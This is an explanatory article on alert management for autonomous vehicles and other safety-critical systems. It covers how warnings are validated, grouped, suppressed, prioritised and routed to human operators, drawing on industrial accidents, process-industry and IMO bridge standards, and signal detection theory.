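# Alert management in safety-critical autonomous systems: how warnings are filtered, ranked and routed to human operators

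## What an alert management service does

An alert management service is software that collects warnings from the many monitors of an automated system and determines which of them reach a human operator, in what order, at which desk and in what form. Ships, airliners, chemical plants and data centres have used versions of it for decades. Companies that run driverless vehicles now need one too, because one remote operator may oversee several vehicles.

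When an autonomous vehicle sends a warning, an alert management service can interrupt the human operator, hold the message until she is free, pass it to a colleague or drop it. Suppose a driverless taxi on a city street meets sheets of silver insulation that have fallen from a lorry and lie across the lane, reflecting the sky. Software that checks the front camera finds little resemblance between its images and those used to train the vision system, so it reports unfamiliar input. The taxi brakes. The remote operator who would normally help is already handling two other vehicles, one stopped behind a delivery van and the other at a police cordon, where it needs permission to turn round. The message gives the service little basis for deciding whether to interrupt her, because mud on the lens or a fallen cyclist in a reflective jacket might have produced much the same one.

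The taxi is an autonomous system, a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out for long stretches without a person directing each one. Its camera software is a monitor, software that checks a running system against a rule, a model of normal data or a limit on risk. An operator is the person who receives the alerts and can act on them. This operator provides remote assistance: she answers queries from the vehicle or advises it, but does not drive it continuously.

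An alert is any message that asks a person to attend to an abnormal condition. The name for handling alerts varies by industry. Mariners call it alert management. IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, defines that term for ships' bridges in its standard *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), and the UK equipment guidance *Bridge alert management* also uses it. The method is less settled. IMPA (2026), the maritime pilots' association, reports that an IMO sub-committee rejected the bridge approach when it began work on engine rooms. Process plants use the term alarm management. In computer operations the usual term is alert triage, especially in security centres, where analysts sort through signs of intrusion. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes such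 centres.

"Alarm" often means the more urgent kind of alert. The plant standard ISA-18.2, quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, limits the term to conditions that require a timely response. A caution on a ship's bridge requires only awareness, but it still counts as an alert.

### Anomaly alerts and assurance alerts

The silver foil triggers an anomaly alert, which reports that data or behaviour differs from what is normal or expected but does not refer to danger. An assurance alert reports that a condition on which the system's safety argument depends may no longer hold. That argument, called the assurance case, explains, with evidence, why the system is safe enough for a stated use.

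Roadworks offer an example. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, start from a claim that a vehicle's detector finds traffic cones well enough. Their evidence is a test in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66 per cent. To that claim they attach a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold. For each camera frame, a monitor works out what share of the cones within a set distance the detector has missed, and a share above the threshold counts against the claim. (They work in a simulator, which supplies the true positions of the cones. A vehicle on a real road would need some substitute, perhaps a second sensor.)

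Those frames could all look ordinary, showing orange cones in good daylight, with nothing for an anomaly monitor to flag. The foil may look strange on camera without contradicting any claim in the safety argument. One event can also raise both alerts, if the argument assumes that camera images will resemble the training images. The distinction matters mostly because it affects who responds and how quickly. Somebody has to respond to the taxi within seconds or minutes, while a safety engineer has to consider what the missed cones mean for the whole fleet and may have to keep it out of roadworks.

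### The life of an alert

An alert can pass through eleven steps between the sensor and the archive, though real products merge some steps or reorder them. *AlertGuardian* (2026), which covers cloud computing, lists only four stages: rule creation, firing, handling and feedback. The longer list makes it easier to see where a warning can be lost.

The first step is *detection*, which turns measurements, such as ten camera images a second, into a finding that gives only the monitor, the vehicle, the time and a score. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, lists what designers must settle beforehand for each monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to confirm or resolve the event. Detection can fail because the monitor doesn't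 cover the condition, uses stale data or has stopped running. Operators then see no alert, just as they would if nothing were wrong, and later steps have nothing to rank.

*Validation* checks that the condition behind a finding is real and lasting, and passes on only confirmed findings. The GDS Way's *How to manage alerts*, guidance for British government digital services, recommends separating sustained trouble from brief network faults, for instance by requiring a condition to stay true for a fixed time before an alert fires. Plant engineers use delay times and deadbands, which ISA (2024), the automation engineers' society, treats as part of basic alarm design. A deadband is a gap between the value that starts an alarm and the value that ends it, so that a tank level hovering at its limit does not set off the same alarm repeatedly. Validation must be strict enough to reject a flash of low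 sun mistaken for an obstacle, but quick enough to leave time for a response. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres during a three-second wait.

After those three seconds, the camera monitor has produced thirty findings about one patch of foil. The laser range sensor has reported that its measurements disagree with the camera's, and the route planner has reported no clear path. *Grouping* should combine all these messages into one alert with a count. *A YANG Data Model for Alarm Management* (Vallin and Bjorklund, 2019), an internet standard for network equipment, treats an alarm as a lasting state of a piece of equipment and identifies it by the equipment, the alarm type and a qualifier. A new notification with the same three values updates the existing entry. This removes repeats, but messages of different types from a single fault remain separate unless the system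 can also correlate them.

Grouping alerts is dangerous when it hides a new problem. Suppose a pedestrian steps round the foil and the camera monitor reports unfamiliar input again. If the service adds that report to an alert the operator has already seen, she won't learn that anything has changed. To guard against this on ships, the IMO requires each new individual alert to set off the combined alert again, and a combined alert may contain only alerts of the same priority.

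*Suppression* withholds an alert from the operator by rule, for a time or in a given operating state. The service checks each grouped alert against the state of the vehicle, then either passes it on or only logs it. A sensible rule would withhold camera alerts while the taxi is in the car wash. Operators can also suppress alerts themselves, which Vallin and Bjorklund call shelving. For airliners, the US aviation regulator requires a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert that is caused by a fault in the alerting function and interferes with safe flying (FAA, 2022). The typical failure is a rule that stays in force after it is no longer needed, such as one that silences camera alerts on a street during building work and is not removed when the work ends.

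The service ranks the remaining alerts by *priority*. IMO defines four classes. An emergency alarm means immediate danger to life or to the ship, an alarm requires immediate action, a warning concerns something that may become hazardous, and a caution calls for awareness. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) adds that the right order can change with the phase of flight. Similarly, the taxi's alert should outrank those for the two stationary vehicles while the taxi is moving towards the foil, but perhaps not once it has stopped in a safe place. Ranking fails when half the list is top priority. It is also limited by what runtime monitors report. *CUBICS* (2026), on the performance of safety-relevant machine learning, points out that they typically report only whether a constraint is violated, not how likely a failure has become.

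*Routing* assigns each ranked alert a destination. On a ship, a collision alert sounds only at the station whose display helps an officer judge it. Some engine alerts appear on the bridge for information, though nobody can acknowledge them there. In the taxi fleet, the foil alert might go to a colleague who is free, the muddy lens alert to the depot, and the missed cones alert to the safety engineers. A badly routed alert reaches someone who lacks the information or authority to deal with it, or reaches two people who each assume the other is handling it.

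The next step, *presentation*, turns the routed alert into something a person sees, hears or feels. For cockpit warnings and cautions, the FAA requires signals to at least two senses and a message that lets the crew identify the condition and any corrective action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a longer list of what to present when a machine hands a problem to a person: the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left. An alert that reads "Unfamiliar input, score 0.93" gives almost none of this information. A much better alert would be "Taxi 12 has stopped short of reflective debris; it can pass on the left if you approve." The FAA also warns against engine fire warnings that could mislead a crew about which engine is on fire, and a remote operator watching three vehicles could similarly mistake which one has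 the problem.

In *acknowledgement*, the operator presses a key to change the alert's state. On a ship's bridge, the sound stops and the flashing light turns steady. Acknowledgement shows that somebody has noticed the alert, but the hazard may be unchanged. The common failure is acknowledging an alert by reflex to stop the noise, which IMO makes harder by requiring officers to acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time.

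*Escalation* raises an alert's priority or sends it to someone else when nobody responds in time. Under the IMO standard, the sound of a silenced alarm starts again if nobody acknowledges it within 30 seconds, and an unanswered warning must repeat or become an alarm within five minutes. Five minutes may suit a ship in open water, but it is too long for a moving car, where a person would often be too slow even if she answered at once. This is one reason for runtime assurance, a design in which a monitor switches to a simpler trusted controller near a safety limit. Escalation to a colleague fails if the colleague is just as busy. Cloud engineers use the word a little differently. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022), a severe alert, or a group of related ones, escalates into an "incident", which is an unplanned interruption or loss of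 performance.

An alert reaches *closure* and leaves the active list when there is evidence that the condition has ended, or when an operator judges that it needs no more attention. Vallin and Bjorklund distinguish the two: only the equipment can clear an alarm and only a person can close it, so an operator may close the foil alert while the foil is still in the road. Assurance alerts take longer to settle. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a violated assumption reopens the claim that rests on it, and new evidence has to come from a proof, a simulation or a manual review. It would be a mistake to close the cone alert because the vehicle has left the roadworks, since the detector has not improved.

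The service saves all of these events in a searchable *record*. IMO asks for the date and time at which each alert began, was acknowledged and ended, with the list available for at least 24 hours. Engineers can use the record to improve the earlier steps, and ISA has a separate technical report on that kind of analysis. A record that holds only the alerts operators saw is a poor one, because nobody can use it to find out what the filter removed.

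The service can also fail as a whole, in which case IMO requires individual bridge instruments to keep announcing their own alerts.

### Hits, misses and nuisances

Each decision to show or withhold an alert has one of four outcomes.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator receives an alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Operator receives no alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

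Because the rows concern the operator, a service that suppresses an alert can cause a miss even when the monitor has detected the hazard correctly. The US Department of Transportation (2013) collects aviation documents on satellite positioning that use the terms "missed alert", "false alert" and "time-to-alert". Delay needs its own measure because a hit that arrives after the last chance to act is little more useful than a miss.

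The table is too coarse to capture nuisance alerts, which are frequent. A nuisance alert is correct but needs no action from the person who receives it. If the taxi can steer round the foil unaided, the foil alert is a nuisance alert, because the input is unfamiliar but the operator has nothing to do. A false alarm reports a condition that is absent, as when a software fault triggers a report of unfamiliar input while the camera shows an ordinary street. False alarms call for a better monitor or stricter validation, whereas a nuisance alert may simply have gone to the wrong person. For example, a low tyre pressure alert needs no action from the remote operator but is useful to the depot mechanic.

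The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that report a real hazard. It depends on the quality of the monitor and on the base rate, which is how often the hazard is present in the situations the monitor checks. When hazards are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

Alert fatigue means that operators respond more slowly or less often after many alerts that needed no action. Trust is the operator's expectation that the system's alerts, and its silences, are correct. It shows in compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, and in reliance, which is taking silence to mean that all is well. After a run of false alarms, an operator may comply less readily and check another camera before she responds. After the system misses a problem, she may rely on it less and keep checking vehicles that have sent no alerts, which takes attention that the other vehicles need.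 According to FAA guidance, frequent false or nuisance alerts in the cockpit add to the crew's workload and lower its confidence, and the crew may then ignore a real alert.

Ndichu and colleagues attribute alert fatigue to a conflict between detection rules tuned to miss very little and the limited number of alerts that analysts can examine. In a hypothetical fleet, 100 taxis each send six alerts an hour, and each alert takes one minute to handle. These 600 alerts would keep ten operators busy without a pause. A higher threshold and a longer validation time might cut them to 60, which one operator could just manage. But the 540 alerts she no longer sees might include one from a taxi whose camera has detected a silver object in the road that is actually a cyclist.

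## Control rooms, cockpits and ship bridges learn to limit and rank alarms, 1979 to 2010

Power stations and refineries had too many alerts decades before driverless taxi fleets existed, and most of the remedies used today come from those industries. Two accidents, fifteen years apart, pushed regulators and companies to write those remedies down.

### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the reactor cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell behind and at one point jammed. Some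 indicators that would have helped were on the back of the control panel.

Engineers now call such a burst, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them, an alarm flood. It usually starts with a single fault. The parts of a plant are connected, so one stuck valve changes pressures, levels and temperatures in many places, and each of those measurements has its own alarm.

The flood of alarms was only part of the operators' trouble. A panel light showed that the control system had signaled the valve to close, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also feared that the cooling system was filling up with water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the reactor core would have escaped damage if they had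 left the supply alone. Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to doubt the light, but would not have corrected it.

Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem. An operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing. The commissioners accepted that the room might be adequate for normal operation.

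The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then paid for research on the question. *Alarms Within Advanced Display Systems* (Danchak, 1982) surveyed five alarm-handling systems from industries with similar problems. Another report for the NRC set out a design philosophy for the hard-wired alarm panels that plants already had. The work continued for years, and *Advanced Alarm Systems* (Brown, O'Hara and Higgins, 2000) revised the guidance that NRC reviewers use, drawing on research into how alarm system design affects operators' performance.

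Meanwhile, alarms had become easy to add. On an old panel, each new alarm needed wiring, a lamp and space on the board, and an engineer who wanted one often had to give up another. With the digital control systems of the 1980s, an engineer could add an alarm by typing in a measurement and a value, and some set alarms at 20 and 80 per cent of every instrument's range out of habit. A few screens also replaced several square yards of panel, so plants added more alarms to tell operators which screen to open.

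On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Investigators from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counted 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes the operators' weaker response to the excessive number of alarms, and also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process. Here too a valve reading was wrong. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

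Operators who constantly receive too many alarms can start to ignore them, as happened at a gas plant in Longford, Australia. Explosions there on 25 September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that the plant's operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. An account quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* adds that the plant's owner, Esso, once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

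### Warning, caution and advisory

A pilot cannot leave the controls to study a printout, so aircraft designers rank cockpit alerts by how soon the crew must notice and respond. The FAA's rule for airliners has three levels. A warning, shown in red, requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution, shown in amber or yellow, requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory, shown in any colour except red or green, requires awareness and may require a later response.

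It helps to separate how soon a crew must know about a problem from how soon they must act on it. An engine fire and the loss of one of several hydraulic systems both need the crew's immediate attention, but only the fire needs immediate action. A plant that ranks alarms only by "importance" loses this distinction.

When to show an alert depends on more than its rank. During take-off the crew has a decision speed, above which it can no longer count on stopping before the end of the runway. If that speed is 140 knots and a cooling fan in the electronics bay fails at 130, a chime might lead the captain to brake hard, which is far more dangerous than flying for ten minutes with a failed fan. The crew would want to know about the same fault before the take-off run. Designers therefore inhibit the alert, which means the system holds it back during the take-off run and shows it once the aircraft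 is safely climbing, if the fault is still there. Some airliners delay even the fire bell for a short time past the decision speed, because the crew is committed to flying and can do little about the fire until the aircraft has gained some height.

Inhibition works well in aircraft partly because flight has few phases and an aircraft can recognise them from its speed, height and the weight on its wheels. Designers can check whether each alert would help in each phase. Refineries have many more operating states, and their engineers began instead by asking whether each alarm should exist.

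### The process-industry method

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British body of companies that run industrial plants, published the first edition of its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. HSE contributed, as did a consortium of plant operators that had grown out of a task force led by the control-systems maker Honeywell. According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* (2016), the guide contained the first widely circulated benchmark figures for the chemical industry. In 2009 ISA published the American standard ISA-18.2, which organized alarm management into a life cycle from the initial policy to routine audits. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted it as IEC 62682 in 2014, and ISA based its own 2016 edition on the IEC text. The three documents largely agree, as their shared history would suggest. Digital Refining's *Demystifying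 alarm management standards*, a vendor's paper, finds similar performance figures in all of them.

The central rule, set out in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, is that every alarm must have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse. Engineers therefore review the alarms one at a time, a job they call rationalisation. For a high-level alarm on a storage tank, they would write down what causes it, what happens if nobody responds (the tank overflows), what the operator should do (close the inlet valve) and how long the operator has to do it. If the tank would overflow four minutes after the alarm and closing the valve takes six, the alarm limit is too high or an automatic shut-off should do the job. A message that requires no action, such as "Pump 3 has started", goes into a log instead of being an alarm.

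Messages that fail the test may still be useful, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of the guide, treats "alerts", "events" and "prompts" separately from alarms. ("Alert" there has a narrower meaning than in shipping.)

Each remaining alarm gets a priority based on the consequence of not responding and the time available to respond. A plant might use a grid like the one below, in which the time bands are illustrative.

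| If nobody responds | Under 5 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes | Over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or a major release | High | High | Medium |
| Damaged equipment | High | Medium | Low |
| Lost production | Medium | Low | Low |

The grid stops an engineer from marking an alarm "high" just because it concerns her own compressor. An alarm about a serious consequence an hour away can rank below one about a smaller consequence two minutes away, since the operator has time to deal with the smaller one first and then the serious one.

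Regulators limit how much risk reduction a plant may claim from alarms that depend on an operator's response. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a low-integrity alarm function that relies on a person counts as reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. A designer must in effect assume that the alarm and the operator together will fail at least one time in ten. If the plant needs a lower failure rate, it must use something other than a warning to prevent the accident.

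### How many alarms are too many

The method also limits the total number of alarms. Human Factors 101 gives the EEMUA limits as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running (144 a day), and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five. Instrumentation Tools' *Control room alarm management practices* reprints HSE's advice to use about three priority levels, with 5 per cent of alarms at high, 15 per cent at medium and 80 per cent at low. If the alarms that sound follow the same split, an operator at a plant running at the 144 limit would get about seven high-priority alarms a day.

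Converted to a common rate, the counts from the accidents look like this:

| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Guide's average for steady running | 1 |
| Longford, ordinary day | 2 to 3 |
| Guide's limit after a major upset | Fewer than 10 |
| Three Mile Island, first few minutes | More than 100 in total |
| Longford, worst shift | About 120 |
| Milford Haven, last eleven minutes | About 250 |

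The ordinary Longford rate in the table, two or three alarms in ten minutes, would not overwhelm anybody, yet the operators had learned to ignore the alarms. The Milford Haven operators had a different problem, because nobody could have read 250 messages in ten minutes. A plant therefore needs limits on both its average and its peak alarm rate, since it could meet the daily average with no alarms for 23 hours and 144 in the last hour.

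The rates and shares above come from summaries and advice that followed earlier editions of the EEMUA guide, which EEMUA revised in 2007, 2013 and 2024. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the latest edition has a new structure, terms that match the standards and added material on remote sites. In the United States, a standards seller still lists ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) as current, although ISA planned to start work on a successor in 2023. A company that wants to put the EEMUA figures in a contract should take the wording from the 2024 edition.

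Plants have trouble keeping to these limits. In a 2016 undergraduate project, Hills compared plant data with the three documents and found that engineers gave high priority to five or six times the permitted share of alarms. Against a limit of 5 per cent, more than a quarter of alarms would be high priority, so the marking would be of little help to operators. This is only one student's analysis, but engineers have a plausible incentive to set priorities too high, since nobody gets into trouble for doing so. Hills also found that targeted suppression could cut the alarm rate by 30 per cent.

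The caps measure the load on the operator but not the hazards she never hears about, so a manager under pressure to reach 144 alarms a day can get there by deleting alarms that mattered. Rationalisation is supposed to prevent this by requiring a written reason for each removal. A plant's alarm rate alone doesn't show whether it removed alarms that operators needed.

### Quietening a flickering signal

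Many alarms in a busy control room are repeats from a few badly adjusted instruments. The storage tank in the earlier example has its alarm limit at 80 per cent. As the tank fills, sloshing liquid and sensor noise make the readings, taken every ten seconds, waver around that limit.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (%) | 79.7 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 80.7 | 81.1 |

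With a plain limit, the alarm starts at 10, 30, 50 and 70 seconds. One slowly filling tank therefore gives the operator four alarms in a minute and a half, which uses up more than half an hour of the plant's alarm allowance.

A deadband removes the repeats. If the limit is L, the width of the band is d and the latest reading is x, the rule is:

- alarm on when x > L
- alarm off when x < L − d
- otherwise no change

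With L = 80 and d = 1, the alarm starts at 10 seconds and can end only when the level falls below 79 per cent. The level never falls that far, so the operator gets one alarm. But if a second problem began while the level was at, say, 79.3 per cent, she would get no new alarm, because the first would not have ended.

Unlike a deadband, which acts on level, a delay acts on time. An on-delay of 20 seconds starts the alarm only after the level has stayed above the limit for that long. The first three excursions are too short to trigger it, so the alarm starts at 90 seconds. With an off-delay, the alarm starts immediately, at 10 seconds, and ends only after the level has stayed at or below the limit for 20 seconds. Both delays produce a single alarm, but the on-delay starts it 80 seconds later than the deadband does.

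The effect of a 20-second alarm delay depends on how fast the tank can fill. Suppose the alarm limit is 80 per cent and the tank overflows at 90 per cent. If the level rises by 0.05 percentage points a second, the operator has 200 seconds between the limit and overflow, and the delay uses up a tenth of that time. If a failed pump control can make the level rise by 0.5 points a second, the operator has only 20 seconds, and the alarm sounds just as the tank overflows. Engineers therefore have to base the delay on the fastest rise that could happen, which may be much faster than any in last month's records.

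A third remedy is to smooth the signal before comparing it with the limit. The Norwegian guidance *Principles for alarm systems design* calls this signal filtering and gives small, rapid oscillations as an example of what filtering should remove. Averaging the last three readings would cut the four alarms in the earlier example to two, at 30 and 70 seconds. Averaging more readings would remove more of the oscillation but react more slowly to real changes.

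None of these helps with a broken instrument. In that case an operator can shelve the alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Suppose the level sensor fails at midnight and she shelves its alarm for eight hours so that she can hear the others. If a technician repairs the sensor at two and the tank begins to overfill at five, the alarm will still be hidden. A sound design therefore keeps the shelving period short, ends it automatically and lists shelved alarms where the next shift will see them.

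State-based suppression uses rules to hide alarms automatically when the state of the equipment makes them irrelevant. For example, it can hide a pump's low-flow alarm after somebody has switched the pump off. The same method can reduce alarm floods. When a compressor trips, dozens of pressure and flow alarms may follow within seconds, all correct and all consequences of the trip. The system can show the trip and withhold the alarms it always causes. It can also mark the alarm that came first, since that alarm is often the closest to the cause.

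Planned changes need the same treatment. Davey's *Display Concepts for Maintaining Alarm State Overview During Unit Evolutions* reports that Canadian CANDU reactors frequently produce more than ten alarms a minute while operators move the plant from one state to another, even when nothing is wrong. That is at least ten times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Davey is concerned that a list of individual alarm changes then moves too fast for operators to follow.

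Every such rule is dangerous because the software may have the wrong state. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve signal showed only that the control system had told the valve to close. A rule that suppressed leakage alarms whenever the signal indicated "closed" would have hidden the leak. The rule needs a measurement of the valve's actual position or of the flow through it, and even then somebody has to decide which alarms no rule may suppress. The Norwegian guidance calls these "key alarms". They must include every important safety-related alarm, and the operator can see and use them even during an overload.

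### A complete specification: the ship's bridge in 2010

Alerts on a ship's bridge need to behave the same way on every instrument, because the radar, chart display, compasses and radio may come from different makers, and an officer may join a ship whose equipment she has never seen. IMO's standard of May 2010, MSC.302(87), specifies how an alert behaves from when it first sounds until it is archived. IMO recommended that governments apply the standard to central alert systems installed on or after 1 July 2014.

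The four priorities differ in what the officer hears and in what she has to do.

| Priority | What it asks of the bridge team | Signal | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate action against immediate danger to life or the ship | Set by a separate IMO code | Set by the same code |
| Alarm | Immediate attention and action | Continuing sound, flashing light | Light turns steady on acknowledgement and goes out when the condition ends |
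| Warning | Immediate attention, no immediate action | Brief sound, flashing light | As for an alarm |
| Caution | Attention out of the ordinary | Steady light | Disappears by itself when the condition ends |

Each alarm or warning is either unacknowledged or acknowledged, and every display on the bridge must show the same state. For example, a warning that an officer has acknowledged at the chart table should not still be flashing at the helm.

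Besides a priority, every alert has a category, which depends on where the officer finds the information she needs to judge it. Category A alerts, such as the collision alert, sound only at the station that raised them, so that she doesn't decide from a line of text elsewhere without looking at the radar. For category B alerts, the text on the central panel is enough, and she can acknowledge them there with one keypress. Category C covers alerts that she can follow but not handle from the bridge, such as certain engine alerts, and the panel shows her whether anyone is dealing with them. If she silences a category C alarm and nobody in the engine room acknowledges it, it sounds again after a set time.

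Priority and category are independent. A collision alarm and an alarm that the officer can judge from a line of text may be equally urgent, but under the standard the officer must go to different places to assess them. This separation is directly relevant to remote operation, where the person who receives an alert may not have the picture needed to assess it.

The central panel must have room for at least 20 recent alerts. It groups them by priority and lists each group in the order the alerts arose. If there are more than fit, the panel must show this clearly, and one keypress must bring up the rest. Where practicable, one situation should produce one alert. IMO also asks that, before any display shows an alert, the system should check whether other equipment has information that could change the alert's priority or presentation, which is broadly what triage software is now meant to do.

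The standard allows combined alerts but restricts them closely. Combining alerts adds steps for the officer, who has to open the group to see what is in it. Alerts that IMO requires may be combined only if they are of the same kind and also appear individually at the station that raised them. Each individual alert may belong to only one group. The officer can temporarily silence a group but generally can't acknowledge it, which keeps her from acknowledging several problems at once. Under the IMO rule mentioned earlier, each new alert sets the group off again, so silencing a group doesn't hide later problems.

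A hypothetical warning that nobody answers shows how the parts fit together. At 02:10 a ship's two compasses begin to disagree by more than a set amount. In this example, the equipment classes this as a category B warning.

The compass unit sounds briefly, the central panel repeats the sound, and a light flashes beside a message. The message must give the officer enough detail to identify the condition and address it. She is on the radio to the pilot station and does not respond. The sound has already stopped and only the light continues, because the rule that sound returns after 30 seconds applies to alarms, not warnings.

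The five minutes end by 02:15 at the latest, and the supplier has set this ship's system to then raise the warning to an alarm. The alarm keeps sounding, and its sound must be impossible to mistake for the warning's. She presses the silence key to finish her call, but the alarm sounds again thirty seconds later because she hasn't acknowledged it. She acknowledges it at 02:16, though the compasses still disagree and she still has to find out which one to trust. When they agree again, the light goes out and the message moves to the history list.

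If the compasses had come back into agreement at 02:13, the light would normally have kept flashing until she acknowledged it. An officer therefore learns of a fault that came and went, but has to press a key for something already over. Designers of quieter systems might instead let the light go out when the fault ends.

The sequence has no clear end if nobody is on the bridge, because the standard does not specify whom to call when the alarm also goes unanswered. A separate watch alarm summons other officers when the one on duty shows no sign of activity, and IMO asks only that the installation manual explain the connection to it. The standard also does not limit how many alerts a bridge may receive in an hour. Researchers later counted these alerts aboard working ships.

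It requires the central panel to show a warning when the panel loses contact with a device such as the echo sounder. The panel must also remove the echo sounder's alerts from the active list, because it can no longer check whether they are true. The echo sounder still has its own buzzer and light. When contact returns, all its active alerts must reappear on the list.

### What changes without a person at the desk

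All these methods rely on engineers knowing beforehand what can go wrong. The tank alarm has a known cause, a known consequence and a response that fits on one line. The alert from the taxi's camera in front of the silver foil has none of these, because "unfamiliar input" may mean debris, mud or a cyclist, and each calls for a different response. Under the plant industry's rule, it would not qualify as an alarm. Yet withholding such alerts until somebody has worked out what they mean would defeat the purpose of an anomaly monitor, which is to detect situations that nobody foresaw.

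Setting the limits is a smaller difficulty. An 80 per cent level always means the same thing, but a camera's novelty score of 0.8 may be routine in rain and a cause for concern in sunshine. Deadbands and delays will still remove flicker from such a score, but they don't help the engineer choose the limit. State-based suppression is harder to apply, because it needs a list of states and a city street has no equivalent of "pump off". A driverless vehicle does have some reliable states (parked, charging, in the car wash), and the old rules work in those with little change.

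The absence of an operator at the desk is the hardest problem to solve. Bridge alerts are designed for one officer on one ship, within earshot of the buzzer and in the same room as an instrument that keeps sounding if the central panel fails. When a driverless taxi loses its connection, no operator is in the vehicle to see its warning light. The 2024 EEMUA guide partly addresses this problem for industrial plants, with sections on unoccupied control rooms, telemetry and the role of field staff in handling alarms. IMO adopted a separate code for autonomous ships in 2026. But a taxi in a traffic lane cannot wait an hour for a technician to drive out, as a pumping station that has lost contact often can.

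When vehicles share an operator, each can also stay within the cap on alarm rate while their combined alerts exceed it. The cap applies to the operator because her attention is limited, but engineers tune the monitors one vehicle at a time. Eleven taxis that each send one alert every ten minutes would all pass the plant test. Together they would send their operator eleven alerts in ten minutes, which counts as a flood by the chemical engineers' example, even before anything has gone wrong.

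## Laboratory studies of false alarms and trust, 1984 to the present

A fleet manager can reduce the number of alerts an operator receives from eleven taxis by raising the score at which each monitor sends an alert, but more hazards then go unreported. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers first applied to radar, gives the threshold that minimizes the combined harm from false alarms and missed hazards. Psychologists have also used it to study what people do when many of their alerts are false.

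### The threshold that costs least

A camera monitor gives some harmless frames a high novelty score and some dangerous ones a low score, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The likelihood ratio, L(x), measures how strongly a score x indicates a hazard. It is how often hazards produce that score divided by how often harmless situations do. If L(x) is 10, hazards are ten times as likely as harmless situations to produce the score.

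Let p be the base rate, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct outcomes cost nothing. An alert costs F if there is no hazard, and silence costs M if there is one. The alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

P(hazard, given x) × M > P(no hazard, given x) × F

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard after the monitor has seen the score are the odds beforehand, p / (1 − p), multiplied by L(x). Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the threshold:

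L(x) > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

The first factor raises the threshold when hazards are rare, and the second lowers it when misses are much worse than false alarms. For a hazard present in one situation in 1,000, the service should alert when L(x) exceeds about 10 if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, or about 1 if a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

Equivalently, the service should alert whenever the probability of a hazard is above F / (F + M). This threshold is 1 in 101 when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so a designer who follows the rule will knowingly send some alerts that are almost certainly false.

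The formula's weakness is that it treats F, the harm from a false alarm, as a fixed amount, such as a minute of the operator's time. If false alarms also make the operator slower to answer the next real alert, the harm is greater and the threshold should be higher. How much higher depends on how people react to false alarms, which the formula does not predict.

### Why a good monitor is mostly wrong

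Suppose a monitor detects 99 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless situations. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would produce these results in 100,000 checks:

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| **Silence** | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 99 / 1,098, or about 9 per cent. Ten of every eleven alerts are false, although the monitor is right 99 per cent of the time, because harmless situations outnumber hazards by 999 to 1 and misclassifying even a small share of them produces many false alerts. Silence is correct in all but one of 98,902 cases, so the operator has much better reason to trust the monitor when it is silent than when it raises an alert.

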